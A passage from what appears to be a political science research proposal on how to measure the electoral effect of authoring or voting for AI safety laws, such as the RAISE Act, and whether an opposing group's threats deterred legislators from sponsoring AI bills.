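**Candidate experiments.** A conjoint experiment could include the choice Manhattan voters faced by showing respondents hypothetical candidates who wrote an AI safety law, voted for it or opposed it. It could estimate how much more support a law's author gains than someone who only voted for it, and how much either gains over an opponent. If authors and supporters did about equally well, Bores's lead role on the RAISE Act would have won him very little against Lasher, even among people who knew about it. But respondents read every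 candidate's record, so the experiment cannot show how many voters would hear about those records in a real campaign.

To find close to 33 races, researchers would probably have to include state legislative primaries as well as congressional ones. Many state legislators have sponsored AI bills and then run for reelection. Researchers could compare the change in each sponsor's margin since the previous primary with the change for similar legislators in the same party and state who sponsored no such bill. Comparing changes in margin would remove much of the advantage that strong candidates have in every election. Researchers should choose the races before they know the results, so that they don't study only the ones that made the news.

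The same records could help measure deterrence. If Leading the Future's threat against Bores frightened legislators, the number of AI bills they sponsored should afterward have fallen more, or risen less, among those who expected a hard primary than among those who expected no opponent. Confidential interviews with legislators and their staff could reveal some of the bills they considered but never introduced.
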